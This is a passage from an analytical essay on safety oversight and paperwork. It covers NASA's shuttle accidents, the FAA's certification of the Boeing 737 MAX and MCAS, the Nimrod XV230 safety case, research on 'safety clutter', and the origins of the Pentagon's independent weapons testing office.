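Another explanation for both accidents is that NASA was short of time and money, and that its bureaucracy played little part. Considerable evidence supports this. When NASA chose Thiokol in 1973, its evaluators ranked the company last of four on design and development, but its bid was the cheapest. Before *Columbia*, managers had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA issued screensavers that counted down to the date. The *Columbia* investigation board held the White House and Congress partly responsible because they had set ambitious goals and then cut the money for them.

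Under the same pressure, however, NASA did stop flying when it recognised a danger. It had grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked fuel-line parts, because engineers could see how such faults would destroy the vehicle. NASA spent time and money on the problems it had classed as serious. Pressure helps to explain why it tested the foam and the O-rings so little, but its earlier decision to class them as minor explains why it put the schedule ahead of these problems and not others. Photographing a shuttle already in orbit would not have delayed that shuttle's launch, though what the picture showed could have delayed the next one.

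The two explanations, bureaucracy and budget cuts, are connected. Vaughan traces some of NASA's attachment to procedure to the cuts. As the agency handed more work to contractors, it needed more formal rules and reports to coordinate them, and it had fewer experienced engineers who could question the results. NASA ended up with more rules and reports but fewer physical inspections. Critics of bureaucracy and critics of austerity can both find support in this, and the accident reports don't provide a way to divide the blame precisely.

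The evidence is also limited to two failures at one agency, studied by people who knew how each story ended. The Columbia board agreed with Vaughan, but Vaughan helped write its report, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Vaughan also concedes that the accidents draw attention away from any mistakes that NASA's procedures prevented on other flights. The cases therefore can't show that the shuttle would have been safer with less procedure. They do rule out the assumption that a long review and a late launch are enough to ensure safety, because *Challenger* had both.

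The accidents also suggest that one delay can make the next less likely. The fuel line repairs were justified, but they used up the slack in the space station schedule. When the foam hit *Columbia*, NASA had no spare weeks before its deadline, and managers who had already halted flights for one danger had a strong reason to hope that the next was only a maintenance problem.

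## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA managed the shuttle and also decided whether it was safe to fly. American airliners need approval from a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can keep a new design out of service and ground one already in service. The shuttle programme had no outside body with that authority. The FAA took about five years to approve the Boeing 737 MAX. One of these planes crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. All 346 people aboard the two planes died.

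### How the FAA approves a design

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers a design rather than a single plane. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which regulations the design has to meet. Engineers then analyse and test each part and make "findings of compliance", formal judgements that the part meets a given rule. After the flight tests, the FAA verifies the findings and documents and issues the certificate. Every plane built to the design then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

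The MAX was the twelfth variant of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing did not need a new type certificate and applied to amend the existing one. Under the Changed Product Rule, the parts a manufacturer alters, and any others the alteration affects, must normally meet current regulations. The rest can meet older ones. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception where meeting a current regulation would be impractical or add little to safety.

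Boeing asked for an exception for the system that alerts pilots to faults, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a display that helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first. In June 2012 a Boeing employee gave a presentation on how to avoid installing this display on the MAX. The display would cost money, threaten the schedule and require more training for pilots of older 737s, so Boeing planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety. The FAA accepted the argument. Some experts think the display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both MAX crashes.

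The House committee dates Boeing's first submission to January 27, 2012. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, dates the application to June 30, 2012. The FAA approved the first model, the MAX 8, on March 8, 2017, so the process took a little over five years by the first date or about four years and eight months by the second. The team treated five years as typical of a major programme.

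Boeing employees did much of the checking during those years through delegation, the practice of letting a regulated company's employees do certification work on the regulator's behalf. These employees, known as authorised representatives, examined their colleagues' designs and made findings for the FAA. An FAA office dedicated to Boeing supervised them, and the office's engineers did the checks that the FAA had not delegated.

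### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Because a 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as an aid to handling at certain speeds and angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air).

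The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its body, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor failed, the following could happen:

1. The sensor gives a reading that is far too high, although the plane is flying normally.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser, and the nose drops.
3. The pilots bring the nose back up.
4. The reading is still wrong, so MCAS activates again.
5. The cycle repeats until the pilots cut the power to the stabiliser or lose control.

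MCAS wrongly pushed down the nose of the Lion Air plane in Indonesia on two consecutive days. On the first, a third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cut-out switches, which worked. The captain later reported several warnings but did not mention the switches, so the next day's crew did not know what had worked. On that flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and 157 people died in the crash.

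According to the joint review team, Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and then adapted it for low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speed, which Boeing needed to meet the FAA's requirements for how a plane behaves near a stall. A safety rule therefore led to a more dangerous system, much as NASA's leak test had damaged the putty in the shuttle's booster joints. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed. One of the two managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, told House investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

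Boeing counted on pilots to correct any malfunction quickly. FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing employees included this finding in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS. The House committee found no evidence that anyone passed the finding to the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

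Airline pilots would have had trouble preparing for such a failure, because their manuals did not mention MCAS. Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the manuals. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the approval.

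### A five-year review in fragments

Many people examined some part of MCAS, but few of them had enough information to see the danger.

| Who | What they dealt with | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer | The 2016 redesign | That MCAS used one sensor and could repeat; the ten-second test result |
| FAA officials responsible for the manual | Boeing's request to leave MCAS out | That Boeing had made MCAS more powerful |
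| The FAA board that assessed pilot training | A draft manual without MCAS | Much of what MCAS did |
| The FAA's Boeing office | Safety documents spread across many files | How the whole system worked, until early 2019 |

Boeing caused some of this fragmentation deliberately. At a June 2013 meeting, employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives agreed. The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing (Insurance Journal, 2020).

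Other gaps came from the procedure, which may have made the danger harder to find. The joint review team found that nobody had updated some certification documents as MCAS changed, and that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of it as a complete system. The paperwork was so extensive and scattered that the team had difficulty judging whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. The team also recommended looking at whether the delegation process could be less "cumbersome and bureaucratic", because the bureaucracy might be stifling necessary communication.

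The FAA's Boeing office first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Its draft report, dated February 8, criticised some of the assumptions but found no breach of the regulations and no need for corrective action. The office never finished the report, and an FAA employee printed a copy of the draft the day after the second crash.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The joint review team was less sure about compliance and asked the FAA to re-examine how it had applied three regulations. Still, none of these reviewers blamed the failure mainly on skipped steps. The chair of the joint review wrote that, as aircraft systems become more complex, meeting every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

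### The House committee's case against Boeing and the FAA

In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House committee published a report written by its Democratic majority staff. The report describes five recurring problems. One is the faulty assumptions behind MCAS, and the other four concern Boeing and the FAA.

**Production pressure.** Boeing had planned to develop an entirely new aircraft, but decided in 2011 to update the 737 instead, when American Airlines was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one category of electronics testing to save money. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement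 could have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In mid-2018 a factory supervisor, Ed Pierson, suggested halting production over safety problems, as the military would. Pierson said a manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

Besides MCAS and the simulator result, Boeing concealed a broken alert. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX planes. Boeing found the fault in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, when it expected to introduce the MAX 10. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as though it worked.

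**Conflicts of interest among authorised representatives.** At least four authorised representatives knew of the ten-second test result and did not report it to the FAA. Another agreed to the delay in repairing the alert. Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

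In one case, FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. The committee also cites a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, in which 49 percent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

The report was written for legislators considering a new law, and its language is often severe. But it relies heavily on Boeing's own emails, test records and interviews, and other investigators confirmed much of the account. The joint review team also heard of undue pressure on delegates. The Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee ran its own inquiry and concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed an official review of the crashes.

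Some of the four problems explain MCAS better than others. Boeing clearly had a financial reason to play the system down. The overruling of specialists explains less, because the FAA's experts did not understand MCAS well enough to raise objections that managers could dismiss.

### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. Officials had mentioned MCAS in a draft but then deleted the reference.

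In December the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed the software, there could be 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the fleet. It still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA repeatedly said it did not have the data to justify grounding the plane.

Over a fleet life of 30 years, the 15 crashes would average one every two years, and officials expected to have new software well before two years had passed. That makes the decision easier to understand, but the average did not rule out a crash within months, and the second plane crashed three months after the analysis. The MAX would also keep flying until someone could show that it should not, a burden of proof similar to the one on the shuttle engineers in 1986.

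The House committee found that the analysis had made little impression on senior FAA officials. In December 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details. HSToday reported that the department's inspector general nevertheless judged the FAA's actions after the crashes to be consistent with its process for assessing risk. According to AirlinerWatch (2023), the FAA had not changed its guidance on such assessments for more than a decade.

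After the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13, 2019. The FAA already had the legal authority to ground it the previous December, and it had an estimate of the danger then.

### The case for letting Boeing check its own planes

Even after two crashes, the joint review team held that letting a manufacturer certify much of its own work does not in itself compromise safety, provided that the regulator stays closely involved. It pointed out that most aviation authorities delegate, because doing so gives them access to expertise they lack. The safety record offers some support for this view. Over the five years before the review, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years.

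That record covers the whole aviation system, so it cannot show how much delegation contributed. The argument from expertise also has a weakness, because a regulator with too few specialists to do the work may have too few to supervise it. The joint review team thought that staff shortages might have kept FAA specialists out of the MAX programme, and found that some engineers in the Boeing office had limited experience of the programme's key technology. The FAA had very few experts on how pilots interact with machines, the subject Boeing got wrong in its assumptions about MCAS.

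Yet Boeing's delegates did notice the flaw. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted those concerns. Neither warning reached the FAA. If the FAA had replaced the delegates with its own less experienced staff, it might have lost the people best placed to see the problem. The joint review team wanted delegates to be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment or of breaking procedure. That change would mostly raise *a* in the formula from the first section, the chance that someone acts on a finding.

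The FAA later ran something close to a trial of delegation. It had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA (2026) reported that findings on production quality over eight months were comparable whichever organisation issued the certificates. It returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 planes on July 20, 2026.

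The result is encouraging evidence about the final check on a finished plane. It has less bearing on MCAS, a design flaw that even a perfectly built MAX would have had. Boeing also knew during those eight months that the FAA was comparing the results, and a delegate may behave differently when the regulator is watching closely.

### The grounding and the 2020 law

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it uses both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. It also dropped its opposition to simulator training. The long halt, like the one after *Challenger*, gave engineers time to correct a known fault.

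However, the renewed testing was not fully independent. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests concerned the assumption about pilot reaction times that had proved wrong in service.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, which added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how pilots use a system, among other things. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. Two are still listed as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule, under which Boeing had modified a design from 1967.

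### The door plug

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody made the required record of the removal, so nobody knew to inspect the panel after workers put it back. The board faulted Boeing's training and supervision, as well as the FAA's oversight of the factory.

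Boeing had completed most of the required steps for MCAS, and the plane was still dangerous. In the factory, a missing form led directly to a missed inspection. Paperwork can protect people when someone designs it to catch a particular mistake and workers use it.

The FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month and later proposed $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The cap's effect is hard to isolate because a strike and the investigations kept output well below it during 2024. An audit found weaknesses in the FAA's own ability to identify and resolve problems on Boeing's production lines, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*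 (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reported that the FAA raised the cap in October 2025.

### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The two remaining versions of the MAX took much longer to approve than the first. The MAX 7, the smallest, first flew in March 2018, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). The FAA approved it on August 3, 2026. The FAA (2026) described "almost a decade of extensive review" and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots receive warnings. For the MAX 8, it had left much of that work to Boeing.

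The longer review led to changes in the aircraft itself. Boeing had to update the flight-control software and the alerting system, and redesign the equipment that keeps ice off the engines. The old equipment, which was also on MAX planes already in service, could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. This hazard was unrelated to MCAS. In 2023 the FAA ordered pilots of the planes in service to limit their use of the equipment in dry air.

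The MAX 10, the largest version, won approval on October 20, 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. The programme included nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. The plane has an improved angle-of-attack system. Shortly before approval, the FAA examined a software fault that affected automated navigation during some abandoned landings and decided it was not a safety concern.

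Nobody has published a breakdown of the extra time, so it is unclear how much of it went into useful checking. Some went to the grounding and to Boeing's manufacturing troubles. In July 2026, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported flight testing as 100 percent complete but the system safety assessments as only 32 percent complete. The FAA approved the plane about three months later. Airways cautions that these percentages were Boeing's own measure of its progress, so most of the analysis may already have existed in draft. The published figures do not show whether the last assessments received as much attention as the first.

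Neither model yet has a service record that could show whether the longer review made it safer than the MAX 8. *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026) reports that the first MAX 10 will go to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027.

The delay also postponed the deadlines for safety changes to planes already flying. These changes include a system for dealing with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall warnings. The deadlines depended on when the MAX 10 was approved, so each month of delay gave airlines another month to fly the older planes without the changes. As Ryan explains, any 737 newly certificated from October 2027 must have these protections, and Boeing's existing MAX planes must receive them by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

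## The Nimrod safety case and the study of safety paperwork

The team that reviewed the 737 MAX found no document that assessed MCAS as a complete system. British regulators require such a document, called a safety case, in several dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and some AI companies have adopted the format. The Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft in March 2005. On September 2, 2006, one of these aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

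The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. After two years he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

### How fuel reached a hot duct

The Nimrod was a military aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner, and XV230 entered service in October 1969. Haddon-Cave traced the fire to design decisions taken over two decades:

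- In about 1969, the manufacturer fitted the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air through a bay low in the fuselage.
- In about 1979, British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit supplied by the same duct. The duct was now hot for much of a flight, and not only while the crew started the engines.
- In about 1989, British Aerospace permanently fitted equipment for refuelling in the air. A tank could overflow while the aircraft took on fuel.

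XV230 had just refuelled from a tanker. Most probably, one of its tanks overflowed through a relief valve in front of the bay. The fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through joints and seals, and touched the duct, which was at about 400°C. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounted that the first warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire extinguishing system. A Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the first fire warning.

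Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the source of the fuel can only be judged by probability. After an overflow, the next most likely source is a leaking pipe coupling. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that if the overflow explanation is right, every part involved was working as its designers intended. In that case, checking XV230 for broken parts would not have revealed the danger. Somebody had to consider how the duct, the valve and the refuelling equipment affected one another, which a safety case is supposed to make people do.

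### Who wrote, checked and signed the safety case

The ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed the fleet, commissioned the safety case from BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

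When BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had recommended only further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately hid the scale of the unfinished work from its customer and gave the impression that the case was ready for signature.

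The customer could have discovered this by reading the reports. But the project team did not read them carefully, and had put a relatively junior person in charge with little supervision. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then worked through the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

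The safety case also contained plain errors about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists several that concern the bay where the fire started.

| What the safety case claimed | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the bay | The bay had neither |
| Crews used the cross-feed duct only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout a flight |
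| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could probably have corrected most of these claims in an afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

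### Why four years were not enough

Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years. The RAF had lost Nimrods in that time, including one after several bird strikes, but never to this combination of faults. The engineers therefore saw their task as confirming that the aircraft was safe, and collected old design documents to do so. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights that the review called this an "archaeological" exercise.

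New evidence did not change the assumption. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The project team and BAE Systems treated the rupture as a one-off and did not reconsider the case. Haddon-Cave applied Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to the earlier acceptance of fuel leaks.

Outsourcing made the problem worse. BAE Systems was judging its predecessors' design, and the ministry relied on that judgement without checking it. QinetiQ was the independent evaluator but never clarified what that role required, and the project team never properly appointed anyone to audit the case. The ministry could therefore cite the approval of an outside expert that had not examined the work.

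According to the review, BAE Systems also rushed the work and cut corners, even though the job took nearly four years. Its supervisors were trying to complete a document, so a longer schedule would have given them more time to produce the same one.

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described a related problem, the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final. Because a serious finding at that stage would force an expensive redesign, they have a reason to explain why each defect is acceptable. The Nimrod's engineers were writing about a design more than 30 years old. If they had begun before anyone installed the refuelling equipment, moving a valve would have been a small change to a drawing.

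Budget cuts are another possible explanation, as at NASA. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years, and it pursued more than 900 cost-saving initiatives. Haddon-Cave blamed this upheaval for distracting people from airworthiness. It helps explain why the project team was overworked and left so much to a junior colleague, but it doesn't explain as well why an adviser signed off reports without opening them.

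Slow procurement contributed to the deaths more directly. The ministry had planned to replace the old Nimrods with a new version, the MRA4, but that programme ran years late. The review concluded that without those delays, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006. Crews went on flying the old aircraft while the replacement was delayed, a risk left out of the usual argument for delay, which is that a late system can't yet hurt anyone.

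### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. The largest was for an independent authority to control military airworthiness. In December 2009 the defence secretary announced the creation of this authority, which became the Military Aviation Authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its own procedures, and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

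Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for risk instead of assuming safety. He thought they should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. He wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. A Risk Case would offer "reasonable confirmation" that people were keeping an aircraft's risks as low as reasonably practicable, rather than proof that the aircraft was safe.

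Many of the criticisms behind these proposals were already familiar. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard that consultants' safety cases were "completely ineffective" and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. Cullen's report came out in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began.

The reforms did not fully solve the problem either. Some years after its creation, the Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were too often just stores of evidence, with nothing connecting it to the claim that an aircraft was safe. The new name has not lasted, and the authority's manual still calls the document a safety case and defines it as a compelling argument that an aircraft "is safe", close to the wording Haddon-Cave had wanted to replace.

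In-house authors may also trust an aircraft too much. Crews at Kinloss would have known that the duct was hot in flight, and that knowledge would have corrected the errors in the table. But they had flown Nimrods for decades and may have been as confident in them as BAE Systems was. The ministry would still have needed somebody with the skill and standing to challenge their assumption that the aircraft was safe.

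### Why safety paperwork persists

Similar documents have been found well outside aviation. Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist, chaired the inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales that infected 157 people, mostly in schools, and killed one. The butcher responsible had a written hygiene plan, as the law required. Pennington found that it contained false statements, specified a physically impossible speed for cooling meat, and left out the step that caused the outbreak. Environmental health officers inspected the business and missed all of these faults.

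Organisations keep producing such documents even after repeated scandals. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer an explanation. By "safety work" they mean activities whose main purpose is managing safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that preventing injury is only one of its purposes. They divide it into four kinds, which *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical essay on their paper, sets out:

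- **Social safety** affirms that the organisation values safety. A manager who opens every meeting with a safety message is doing this.
- **Demonstrated safety** is proof for outsiders, such as regulators and customers.
- **Administrative safety** consists of making rules and following them.
- **Physical safety** changes the workplace or the equipment. Shielding the Nimrod's duct would have been an example.

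For eighteen months, the Nimrod safety case served adequately as a demonstration of safety. Regulations had required a safety case since September 2002, and the ministry had one with the right signatures. The aircraft flew safely on most days whether the analysis was good or bad, so daily operations gave nobody a reason to doubt it. When disasters are rare, an organisation quickly notices that a report is late but may take decades to discover that it is wrong.

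*Smoke Screen Safety* objects that the four categories rest on assumptions about what safety is, and argues that safety is about helping people tackle risk. That may be a fair complaint about the categories, but the distinction between an activity and its effect still holds. A more serious limitation is that Rae and Provan present a theoretical model and do not measure how much safety work is useless. They accept that some of it prevents injuries.

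Observation of safety staff gives the theory some support. For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) closely studied safety professionals in their own workplaces. These professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work. They found physical changes hard to achieve within their organisations, and often could not state the objective of a task. When their advice conflicted with the aims of line managers, the managers' aims came first. Ethnography is good at showing how people spend their days and why, but not how common a pattern is across industries.

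### Clutter, and attempts to remove it

Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. Clutter accumulates when workers have to enter the same information on two forms, when managers apply a rule for dangerous jobs to harmless ones, or when a procedure is more detailed than the risk justifies. It uses up time that could go into useful checks. It can also make workers cynical, so they fill in the important forms as carelessly as the pointless ones.

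Adding a rule is much easier than removing one, because a manager who introduces a form after an accident appears to have responded, while one who abolishes a form may be blamed for the next accident. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that building firms often reacted to serious incidents with blanket requirements, which then applied to work where the original danger was absent. Some practices survived from habit, and others rested on false beliefs, such as that a low overall injury rate means a low risk of serious injury. A fall in the number of cut fingers, for example, does not show how likely a crane is to collapse.

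Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a trial that the Logan Water partnership in Australia began in 2019 to separate useful safety paperwork from the rest. The trial covered five routine controls, including permits, site inductions and cards on which workers recorded that they had stopped to think before a task. It found the cards a waste of time and credibility, and recommended abandoning them and cutting the generic material from inductions. Permits to work, which authorise a specific hazardous job, also created a lot of clutter, but the trial concluded that they still had a use.

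The article's title names productivity, savings and job satisfaction as the benefits, so the trial is better evidence that firms can drop some paperwork without much loss than that dropping it prevents injuries. Its mixed results are still useful. A permit makes somebody check a particular danger before work begins, much like the removal record that was missing in Boeing's factory, while a card that says "I thought about safety" could be filled in before or after the job by someone who hadn't considered any danger.

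### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who co-wrote the study of NASA's shrinking safety panel, thinks safety cases have problems beyond poor execution. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued against making them the basis of regulation in the United States. She summarised two of her reasons in an engineers' email discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them, and reviewers who follow the argument pick up the same bias. Regulators also need a great deal of expertise to judge each argument. Leveson would rely more on prescriptive rules drawn from past accidents.

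The Nimrod case closely fits the first criticism. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, citing research that suggests an unbiased safety case may be impossible to write. But the FAA's largely prescriptive rules did not anticipate MCAS, and rules based on past accidents help least with a new kind of system, which has had no accidents.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because governments usually impose safety cases on industries that are already dangerous. Britain introduced them offshore in 1992, after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people.

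The main figure on the other side also comes from the North Sea. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, reports an estimate by the risk-management company Det Norske Veritas that safety cases there saved more than twice what they cost. The estimate compares actual losses with losses predicted from the industry's past record. It counts only insured losses, so the full saving could be larger. But the saving could also be smaller, because operators were improving their equipment in the same years and, if the past record included Piper Alpha, losses would probably have fallen afterwards even without safety cases.

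Better evidence is hard to find. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases across several industries and noted studies that found little evidence of their effectiveness as a tool for regulators. Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His opinion is informed, but his inquiry examined a failure and had no successful case to compare it with.

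Defenders say that paperwork preserves knowledge, makes it clear who is responsible, and gives people who disagree something to cite. As an example of preserving knowledge, an engineer in the email discussion described a three-year rail project with 50 staff. As people came and went, the safety case recorded which hazards the team had dealt with and the evidence for each. This is one person's account of their own project, but the mechanism is plausible.

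The Nimrod paperwork made responsibility clear, but only after the crash. Haddon-Cave could name and criticise ten people because their roles and signatures were on record. The paperwork might have deterred carelessness if the people signing it had expected anyone to check it.

The safety case could also have helped a dissenter. It listed H73 as open and unclassified, so a mechanic worried about fuel near the duct could have used it to show a commander that the engineers had never finished assessing the danger. But people could open the full safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester, far from Kinloss in the north of Scotland.

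## The Pentagon's independent weapons testing office

The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off reports it had not read. Congress created a permanent office to evaluate American weapons and set out its duties in law. The office is known by its head's title, Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It is part of the Pentagon but separate from the army, navy and air force officials who develop weapons, and it reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Some of the officials who develop weapons have long complained that testers delay them. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the office's civilian posts, saying this would get weapons to the armed services faster.

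### Why Congress wanted a second opinion

The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office in 1983. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), also signed by Representative Donald Norcross, traces the vote to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says troops received the M16 without adequate testing. In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, which measures how well a weapon survives enemy munitions and destroys its targets. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier.

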